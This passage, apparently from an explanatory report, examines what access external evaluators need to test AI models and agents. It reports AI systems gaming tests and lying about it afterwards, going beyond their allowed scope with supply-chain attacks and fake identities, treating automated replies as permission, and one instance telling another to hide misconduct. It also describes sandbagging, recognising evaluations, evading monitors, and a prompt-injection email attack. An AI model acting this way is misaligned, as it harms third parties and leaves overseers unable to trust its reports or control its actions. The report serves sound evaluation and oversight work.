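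The table shows scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
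| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge that representation rerouting had suppressed, while the best prompt attack raised the score by only two points. A black-box tester would probably have concluded that the method had worked. Some of the prompt attacks used the model's gradients to search for effective wording, which an ordinary user of a closed model cannot do. Tamper attack resistance held up better against tampering, but it made the model's writing much less fluent.

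Fine-tuning probably revealed biology the model already knew rather than teaching it the subject. The same attacks raised the original model's score by only one point (first row of the table), so there was little in them for it to learn. The fine-tuning was also brief, with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step restored more than 25 points.

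Che and colleagues also tested whether evaluators can use fine-tuning to predict how well prompt attacks that don't exist yet might work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a better upper estimate of what a model can do than prompting does, but the five exceptions show that this estimate can still be too low.

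All 65 models came from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The estimate may also be too pessimistic for a closed model, because criminals cannot normally fine-tune it. The estimate becomes realistic if someone steals the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Tampering can damage a model, so a low score afterwards may mean that the attack broke the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that collects such attacks, therefore measures general ability as well as harmful answers.

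### A contest over hidden ability

Fine-tuning worked well on suppressed knowledge, but evaluators may also want to know whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately hiding what it can do. This is harder to determine. Taylor and colleagues used a game to test whether evaluators could tell. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, scored badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging.

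In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train them. The table shows the blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its estimates.

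| Model | What it really did | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Blue team's estimate, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; a weak model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

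The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, so its wrong answers looked natural. Prompting also misled the blue team, because irrelevant prompts sometimes improved the models that were not sandbagging more than they improved Cedar.

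The internal method did better than prompting. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's activations, to identify deception. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on their correct warning about Cedar.

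In the second phase, the blue team exposed Cedar through training. It trained Cedar repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test, and Cedar's score on the whole test jumped. The team had no time to do the same for Oak on the hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed Oak too. More access led to only one more correct answer partly because the team had too few hours to use it.

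Training also raised the scores of some models that were not hiding anything. Baobab gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Oak gained 35 points, well above the 13 that its password unlocked. Training is therefore better for measuring how well a model can perform than for proving that it was hiding something. That measurement is usually enough for an evaluator who needs to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

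The innocent models were an important part of the design because auditors who have practised only on guilty models may not know how often they would accuse an innocent one. In an earlier blinded game, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, the auditors did not face innocent models built to mislead them. Taylor and colleagues ran a practice round with simpler models, and the blue team accused none of the innocent ones.

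The training result also has limits. A password is an artificial reason to underperform, and a model that sandbagged for its own goals might resist training better. The worked answers also came from a stronger model, Claude Opus. Evaluators testing the strongest model available would need human experts to write the answers instead, which may be impossible for tasks that no human has completed.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

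In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditors could discover a model's tendencies, whereas sandbagging concerns its capabilities. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, another open model from Meta. One version flattered users, one invented citations, and one was secretly loyal to a particular country. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, which made 56 models.

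An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time to see how much each one helped. The agent finished each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if at least one was correct.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
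| Chat, plus text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's side of the conversation with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The helper model was essential because it wrote many varied prompts at once. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned a behaviour from example conversations. Steering the models towards honesty made the agent less successful overall.

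This counts against the claim that white-box access is always better, especially since several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which invests heavily in studying model internals. But it does not show that a chat window is enough, because both techniques require control over the exact format of the input, which ordinary chat products do not offer. Text completion sends the model raw text without the usual markers of a conversation, and the second technique has the model write the user's next message.

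Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent ignored the tool, could not pick out the evidence from the noise, or did not form a guess from it. A more capable agent or an experienced human might learn more from the same access. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

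### Models that recognise a test

Planted secrets test whether an evaluator can find something. Even an evaluator who looks in the right place can be misled by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model may behave better during the test than afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did. Asking more questions of the same kind does not help much if the model recognises them all as tests.

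Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study how reasoning about being tested affects the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In the reverse experiment, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

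The two experiments started from different rates, so they presumably used different sets of runs. Their results are still consistent, since the model behaved worse without test-aware reasoning and better with it. Someone who could only read the chain of thought might have noticed that test-aware reasoning and better behavior occurred together, but would have had to edit the reasoning to show that it affected the behavior. Reading the reasoning requires only the broad kind of black-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe, while editing it requires more.

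The experiment does not show what o3 would do in ordinary use. Removing a sentence can change the rest of an argument, and a model might still recognise a test without writing that down. The model also still took covert actions 18.6% of the time when the researchers told it, in effect, that it was being tested.

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being evaluated even when it did not say so. Anthropic first removed test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation. In the rest, it used an activation verbalizer, which converts the model's activations into a short description in English, at the point where the model was about to answer. Of the model's turns in these conversations, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were unclear and 7.6% showed some awareness.

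The model never put most of that awareness into words. Apollo Research cites unverbalised awareness in 6.5% of turns and verbalised awareness in 0.8%. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card, adds that both kinds appeared in another 0.3%. An evaluator who could read everything the model wrote, but nothing else, would therefore have caught awareness in about 1.1% of turns, when it was present in 7.6%.

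In one test, a simulated user asked the model to buy highly enriched uranium on a fictional illegal marketplace. The model refused and discussed the danger of nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. But the activation verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation in which the user was becoming more manipulative.

For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's use of the model for programming. Only seven (about 0.3%) showed unwritten awareness, and none showed the written kind. This suggests that the tool was not reporting awareness everywhere. But the programming work was less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

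The company also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation verbalizer. Nobody has an independent way to check what the model recognised, so the 6.5% figure is better evidence that the model sometimes recognises a test without writing that down than of how often this happens.

To see whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the related internal patterns in an earlier version and repeated its tests. The model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The ordinary tests had probably made the model look slightly safer than it was in some respects, but there was no sign that its good behaviour hid a completely different character.

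The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic called the rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports a more reassuring result from July 2026. It found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The comparison is useful, but evaluation awareness could have improved the results of all the models.

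Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. It wants them to have access to activations and an interface for turning down the model's awareness. Apollo carries out such evaluations for AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The evidence supports part of the argument. The awareness that o3 expressed in writing affected its behavior, and an evaluator without access to internals has no good way to look for awareness that a model never writes down. But Anthropic's results do not establish that awareness distorts every test.

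### Are the internal methods reliable enough?

The poor results from probes and steering raise the question of whether internal methods are good enough to justify the access. One difficulty is that researchers choose the label for each pattern they find, and the label may be only partly right. Anthropic identified a pattern in Mythos Preview that it associated with unsafe and risky code. In one test, the model searched for login credentials it was not supposed to use. Weakening the pattern made this less common, as expected, but moderately strengthening it did too, because the model refused the task more often.

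Training data can sometimes explain a model's behaviour better than its internals can. When certain kinds of misbehaviour became more common during the later stages of training, Anthropic had trouble tracing the change to particular internal patterns. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases and commands led it to examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour. An evaluator with the data and a text search tool could have done the same without access to the model's activations.

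Apollo Research and Taylor and colleagues also disagree about how easily training can defeat methods that read a model's activations. Apollo argues that signals in activations are harder to hide through training than signals in outputs. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that developers can train models to evade detectors that read activations, and the rules of their own game barred the red team from trying this. Probes are therefore more trustworthy if the developer has not used them in training. An external evaluator may have an advantage here because it can keep its probes secret from the developer.

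The best argument for reading a model's internals is that it might one day show that a behaviour is absent, which no finite number of questions can do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its opinions to please conservative or liberal users. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to, the model would have little basis for pandering. But this would be convincing only if the classifiers could find the information when it was there, and the probes that failed on Oak suggest they may not.

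For now, sceptics are right that a model should not be released just because a probe finds nothing wrong. Their doubts apply less to fine-tuning and editing the chain of thought, because the evaluator changes the model or its reasoning and observes how it behaves, without having to interpret activations. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator would probably gain more from fine-tuning than from examining activations in detail. Activations are still worth having, even with imprecise tools, for checking whether the model recognised the test without saying so, because its outputs may contain no sign of it.

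### When outcomes are enough

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, argues that an audit doesn't need deeper access. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply to Casper and colleagues on her blog mathbabe, she argues that an audit should decide whether a system is harming people, and that finding the cause is someone else's job. She adds that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find ones that are easy to fix.

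Casper and colleagues argued that black-box testers must guess which inputs matter, because they cannot try them all. O'Neil answers that she does not need to guess, because she uses all the records she can get of how a system treated real people. If an algorithm gives Black patients less care than other patients with the same needs, an auditor can find this in the records without knowing how the algorithm reached its decisions. She considers most explanations of algorithms worthless, and would rather run several tests for discrimination and see whether the system passes them consistently.

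This argument is strong when applied to systems that make many similar decisions with measurable results, such as hiring tools, loan software and programs that decide who gets medical care. Patients of one race could still receive less care even if a probe found no trace of race in such a system's activations. The records also largely avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because they come from ordinary use.

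But O'Neil's audits rely on more than questions and answers. The company has to hand over its records, sometimes because a regulator insists, so a tester with only a chatbot account could not do the same work. These records are part of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. They can still be misleading if they leave out people who never applied, or if the groups being compared differ in a way nobody recorded.

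Like monitoring a medical product after sale, her method can detect harm only after it has happened often enough to count. Before a model's release, there are no records of its ordinary use. She also relies on consistent test results, which assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The experiment on o3 gives reason to doubt that assumption. A hidden response to a secret password could be missing from years of records because nobody had typed the password.

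A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications could learn from its records whether the model rejects some groups unfairly, and access to the weights would add little. The records would not show whether the same model could help someone break into the bank's computers. To test that, an evaluator would need at least a version of the model with reduced mitigations, and preferably the ability to fine-tune it.

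## What more must an evaluator have when the system acts through tools?

A bank that wants to know whether a language model could break into its computers has to test the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and makes it an agent. The model only produces text, so it needs the scaffold to act. Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can do and what they tend to do, so an evaluator who has the model's weights could still misjudge an agent built on it.

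At least seven things besides the weights affect how an agent behaves. An evaluator needs to be able to see and change each one, because the surest way to find out what one part contributes is to change it and rerun the test.

| Part of the agent | What the evaluator needs to see | What the evaluator needs to set or switch off | Likely error otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | What it carries from one step to the next, and what it drops | The choice between the developer's scaffold and another | A poor scaffold hides an ability |
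| Tools | Every tool, each call to it and what came back | Adding, removing or simulating a tool | The evaluator misses a danger that needs a missing tool, or credits the model with a tool's work |
| Permissions | The accounts, files and networks within the agent's reach | Tighter and looser limits | An accidental advantage inflates the result, or a tight limit hides a danger |
| Memory | What the agent stored earlier and when it reads it | Clearing, filling or freezing the store | One run affects the next, or problems that build up over weeks never appear |
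| Instructions | The system prompt, the wording of the task and any automatic replies | Different wordings | The evaluator mistakes obedience to one wording for a general habit |
| Computing budget | The tokens, time and money each run used | Higher limits | An unfinished run looks like inability |
| Monitors | Alerts, interruptions and the thresholds behind them | On, off, or recording without interrupting | The evaluator credits the model with restraint when a monitor stopped it |

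### What the scaffold carries forward

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, or harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries only those notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

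ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The table shows four of the six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, and rounds the cost of each set of runs to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
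| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The model, Astra, was the same throughout, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 34 percentage points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run.

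Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model does with its own provider's features. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability should usually give more weight to the higher score, because an attacker can choose a scaffold too. Anyone comparing two models has to use the same harness for both. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same.

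OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI benefits from settings that make its models look better, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support this finding.

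Evaluators therefore need the developer's best scaffold and instructions for using it, since they may not have time to find the right settings themselves. They also need permission to use other scaffolds. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code. Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It does not compare them with the results from its human tests, because the human players had no code interpreter.

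ARC Prize could not read the reasoning that the adapter preserved, whereas in the Standard harness everything the model carried forward was in visible notes. The harness with the best score therefore gave the evaluator less evidence of how the model achieved that score. Developers can solve this problem by also giving evaluators the raw reasoning.

### Where the agent starts and what it may touch

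A mistake in an agent's permissions can change what a test measures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted attack route. The agent had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

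A configuration error in the router of AISI's cyber range let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports this and several other limits, including that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. The results therefore show what the agents can do once they are inside such a network, but not that they could get in. AISI plans to test agents starting both outside and inside the network next time.

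AISI could find and disclose this error because it had built the environment itself. If the developer hosts the test, the evaluator needs the network settings and access records to make the same check, because the results alone don't show whether an agent broke through the security controls or used access that someone had left open.

Restricting an agent too much causes the opposite error, because a tester who cuts off the internet may never learn what the agent would do with downloaded tools. AISI enabled internet access in another cyber exercise for this reason, and its agents then acted against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt for that exercise had listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. Only permissions limit what an agent can reach, whatever its instructions authorise. To test whether an agent obeys a restriction,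 an evaluator has to leave the forbidden action technically possible, preferably inside a simulation.

### Why a final score needs a transcript

METR gives an AI agent more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task the agent would complete half the time. It calls this length the 50% time horizon.

METR (2026) published three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

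| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; it discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks and the automatic scorer records six passes. The transcripts, which record everything the agent wrote and did, show that it copied a hidden answer in four of those six. The pass rate is 60% if the copied answers count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and 33% if they are discarded, which leaves two passes in the remaining six attempts.

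None of these is the agent's true success rate, because nobody knows whether it could have solved the four tasks without cheating. To find out, the evaluator would have to fix the tasks and run them again. Discarding attempts also removes the tasks on which the agent cheated most, which may be the hardest ones. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which partly explains the middle estimate's wide interval.

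An evaluator who received only passes and failures from METR's tests would have arrived at the largest estimate with no warning that anything was wrong. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. When its own measurement failed, METR had to rely more on information from the developer.

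Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for a transcript. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on cyber tasks at least some of the time. When AISI asked them afterwards, they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The chain of thought was not enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which can vary how much reasoning it writes before each action, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

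Evaluators need a record of what the system does as well as what it writes. For each step, a complete transcript would include the text the model received, its reply, any command it sent to a tool, the tool's response and the time. It would also record when a monitor or a person stepped in. Evaluators have to arrange this logging before the test begins, because some of the evidence disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that systems rarely save the exact text assembled for the model at each step, even though it is among the evidence closest to the model's decision.

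Long transcripts are also hard to review. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. Even if some of those tokens were the same text processed repeatedly, a person could not read every run closely. AISI combines manual review with an automated monitor, a language model that searches transcripts for cheating. AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had already found, and it treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some cases. An evaluator who receives only a developer's summary of the transcripts cannot check a monitor this way.

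### Testing with the safeguards off and on

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested how it behaved during simulated security work. Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block attacks, were switched off. In some of these simulations, the model targeted software outside the scope of its task with a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with a component that other people build into their programs. It also created fake identities to deceive the software's developers.

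Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. AISI then rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear wording cannot explain all of its behaviour.

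Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A product might instead send the question to a person, who could refuse. The automatic reply therefore influenced the result, so an evaluator has to be able to see and change the reply, as with the system prompt.

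The 29.2% figure measures what Astra did without its filters, in one set of simulated situations. It doesn't show how often customers would see such an attack, because AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. A test of the deployed configuration would measure how often they succeed. Suppose Astra's safeguards stopped 95% of these attacks, while those around GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 70%. The rates that remained would be:

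Astra: 29.2% × 0.05 ≈ 1.5%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% × 0.30 ≈ 1.9%

With these invented figures, the model that attacks more often would be part of the slightly safer product. But if someone stole the model or bypassed its filters, the first set of rates would matter again.

A test with the safeguards on should also record when they act, because a filter that blocks the final malicious file may do nothing about the fake accounts the agent created an hour earlier. The test should include legitimate work too, since a filter that interrupts too many ordinary programming jobs may soon be switched off.

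OpenAI's own test was more reassuring. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It gave the model difficult or impossible tasks to see whether it would exceed its scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the announcement for leaving out independent findings that appeared in OpenAI's longer system card.

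The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different situations. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of overstepping that OpenAI already knew about, but not a different kind. To check this, outsiders would need OpenAI's test environment, its transcripts and some information about Astra's training. AISI also warns that the models it tested may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

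Evaluators face a similar choice with monitors. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that monitors were checking all agentic uses of Astra, including in training and evaluation, and could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. If a monitor stops an agent during a capability test, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the agent could not finish the task, but if the evaluator switches the monitor off, the test can't show whether the monitor works. A mode that records alerts without interrupting the agent would let the evaluator test both the agent's capability and the monitor's detection in the same run. It should be used only where the agent cannot do real damage.

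OpenAI wrote that its monitors evaluate the chain of thought. AISI found that models often cheated without writing about it, which suggests that such monitors also need to check actions. To test this, an external evaluator must be able to give the monitor transcripts with known misconduct, including some where the written reasoning looks innocent, and see which ones raise an alert.

### How many runs, and how long?

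Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an agent oversteps its permissions in no more than about 1% of runs. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

So 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1%, the same result as the 3/*n* rule for clinical trials. If each run takes eight hours, the evaluator needs:

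300 × 8 = 2,400 hours

2,400 ÷ 5 runs at once = 480 hours, or 20 days

Those 20 days assume the machines run day and night. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for external evaluations, evaluators often need at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. The evaluator could review transcripts while the tests ran, but would have only eight days left to build the tests, fix mistakes and write up the results. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. An upper bound of 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a failure, or 200 days.

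Runs can also last much longer than eight hours. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The table uses those medians as rough averages.

| Length of each run | Total time for 300 runs | With five runs at once | Approximate cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2,400 hours | 20 days | – |
| 15.4 hours | 4,620 hours | 38.5 days | $50,000 |
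| 42.6 hours | 12,780 hours | 106.5 days | $129,000 |

Being able to do more runs at once would help evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, ended up with six calendar days to evaluate Astra, according to NPR. To finish 300 eight-hour runs in six days, an evaluator would need to do 17 at a time. If each run took 42.6 hours, only three could be done one after another in that period, so the evaluator would need to do 100 at a time. A developer that offers a week of access but limits the number of requests may therefore make the test impossible.

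Cutting each run short would save time but could hide the ability being tested. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours or more, so all of those would have counted as failures under an eight-hour limit. In a post on computing limits, AISI reported that raising the limits changes how capable an agent appears, how difficult a task it can solve and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. Three hundred short runs without a successful attack may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the 1% bound suggests.

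Showing that an agent can do something takes far fewer runs than showing that it rarely misbehaves. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on that network is at least 78%. Evaluators should consider this difference when dividing a limited budget, because a few long runs with a good scaffold can establish a dangerous ability, while a claim that an agent rarely misbehaves needs hundreds of runs.

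The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent keeps its memory between them, a mistake in the first run could affect the next 299. Even with the memory cleared, an evaluator learns little about other tasks from 300 repeats of one. Running 100 varied tasks three times each would usually be better, although the evaluator should be cautious about treating the three repeats of each task as independent.

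### An assistant with email and code tools

Suppose an assistant reads a user's email, searches the company's documents, writes and runs code, and sends replies. A policy check blocks outgoing emails that contain confidential files. An evaluator wants to know whether a stranger could steal a file through prompt injection, by sending the user an email with hidden instructions for the assistant.

The evaluator sets up a test account with invented files, sends it 300 different malicious emails, and asks the assistant to deal with the inbox after each one. No file leaves the account. An evaluator with access only to the public product can calculate that the success rate for this kind of attack is probably below 1%, but cannot tell why the attacks failed. The assistant may have ignored the instructions, a spam filter may have removed the emails before the assistant saw them, or the policy check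 may have blocked the replies.

The transcripts might show that the assistant read all 300 emails and tried to send the file in 60 cases, and that the policy check stopped it every time. The model would then have obeyed the stranger 20% of the time. The policy check would have faced only 60 attempts rather than 300, so its failure rate could still be as high as about 5% (3 ÷ 60). A customer who switched off the check, or gave the code tool unrestricted internet access, might lose a file in one attack out of five.

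An evaluator who controls the settings can test those possibilities directly. They can switch off the policy check, remove the code tool, shorten the list of folders the assistant may open, or add a rule to the system prompt about instructions in emails. They can also plant a false note in the assistant's memory and see whether it affects a conversation a week later.

| Question | Public product | With transcripts and settings | With the model's internals as well |
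|---|---|---|---|
| Did the file leave the account? | Yes, if the evaluator controls the receiving mailbox | Yes | No further help |
| Did the assistant read the malicious email? | Only a guess | Yes | No further help |
| What stopped the attack? | Only a guess | Yes | No further help |
| What happens with other tools or permissions? | Only if customers can change them | Yes, by changing them and repeating the test | No further help |
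| Would a better-worded email succeed? | By trial and error | By trial and error, with the logs as a guide | Gradients can speed up the search |
| Did the model recognise the test without writing so? | No | No | Perhaps, with imprecise tools |

Internals are most useful for the last two questions. They would not reveal that an administrator had given the assistant access to the wrong folder, because that mistake is in the settings. For most questions about this assistant, an evaluator would learn more from complete transcripts and control of the settings than from the weights.

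One company may not be able to provide all of this. *AI Forensics* describes a financial firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, starts to recommend a fraudulent product and later makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts, the document store and the tool records, but cannot examine the model. The model's developer can check whether harmful training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator may see only the harmful results unless both companies cooperate. If the email assistant is also built on another company's model, an evaluator testing it before release would need agreements with both companies.

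### Agents that work together

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One may plan a job and assign parts of it to others, which report back. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds "a lot more sources of variance" to the results.

Suppose a company runs 20 agents on a job, and each has a 1% chance of exceeding its permissions. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). But agents that exchange messages don't act independently, and one may persuade others to do the same or warn them about a monitor. A test of one agent alone could not have revealed the incidents OpenAI has told METR about, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct.

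When an attack is split among several agents, each agent's transcript may look harmless. One agent could collect the names of employees, another could write a convincing email and a third could send it to all of them. To see the whole attack, the evaluator needs the messages between the agents, their shared files and memory, and a record of which agent started which. The evaluator also needs to know each agent's permissions, because an agent with few permissions may be able to ask another to act for it. Blocking messages between particular agents and repeating the test would show whether the communication contributed to the result.

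### Agents used only inside the developer

AI companies use their own agents to write software and run experiments, often before they release the model. These agents may have access to source code and computing resources that customers would not get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument. Its point about timing still holds, because a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm from an agent that has been working inside the company for months.

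Testing the model elsewhere would also miss much of the risk. An outsider can copy the scaffold, but cannot easily reproduce a company's internal network, its staff's habits or the work they give to agents. OpenAI can come closer, and its system card for Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. To check that result, an outsider would need a sample of the tasks and transcripts, including some without flags, because fewer flags could mean that the agent behaved better or that the monitor missed more.

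METR raised this problem in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was fairly reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. But if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

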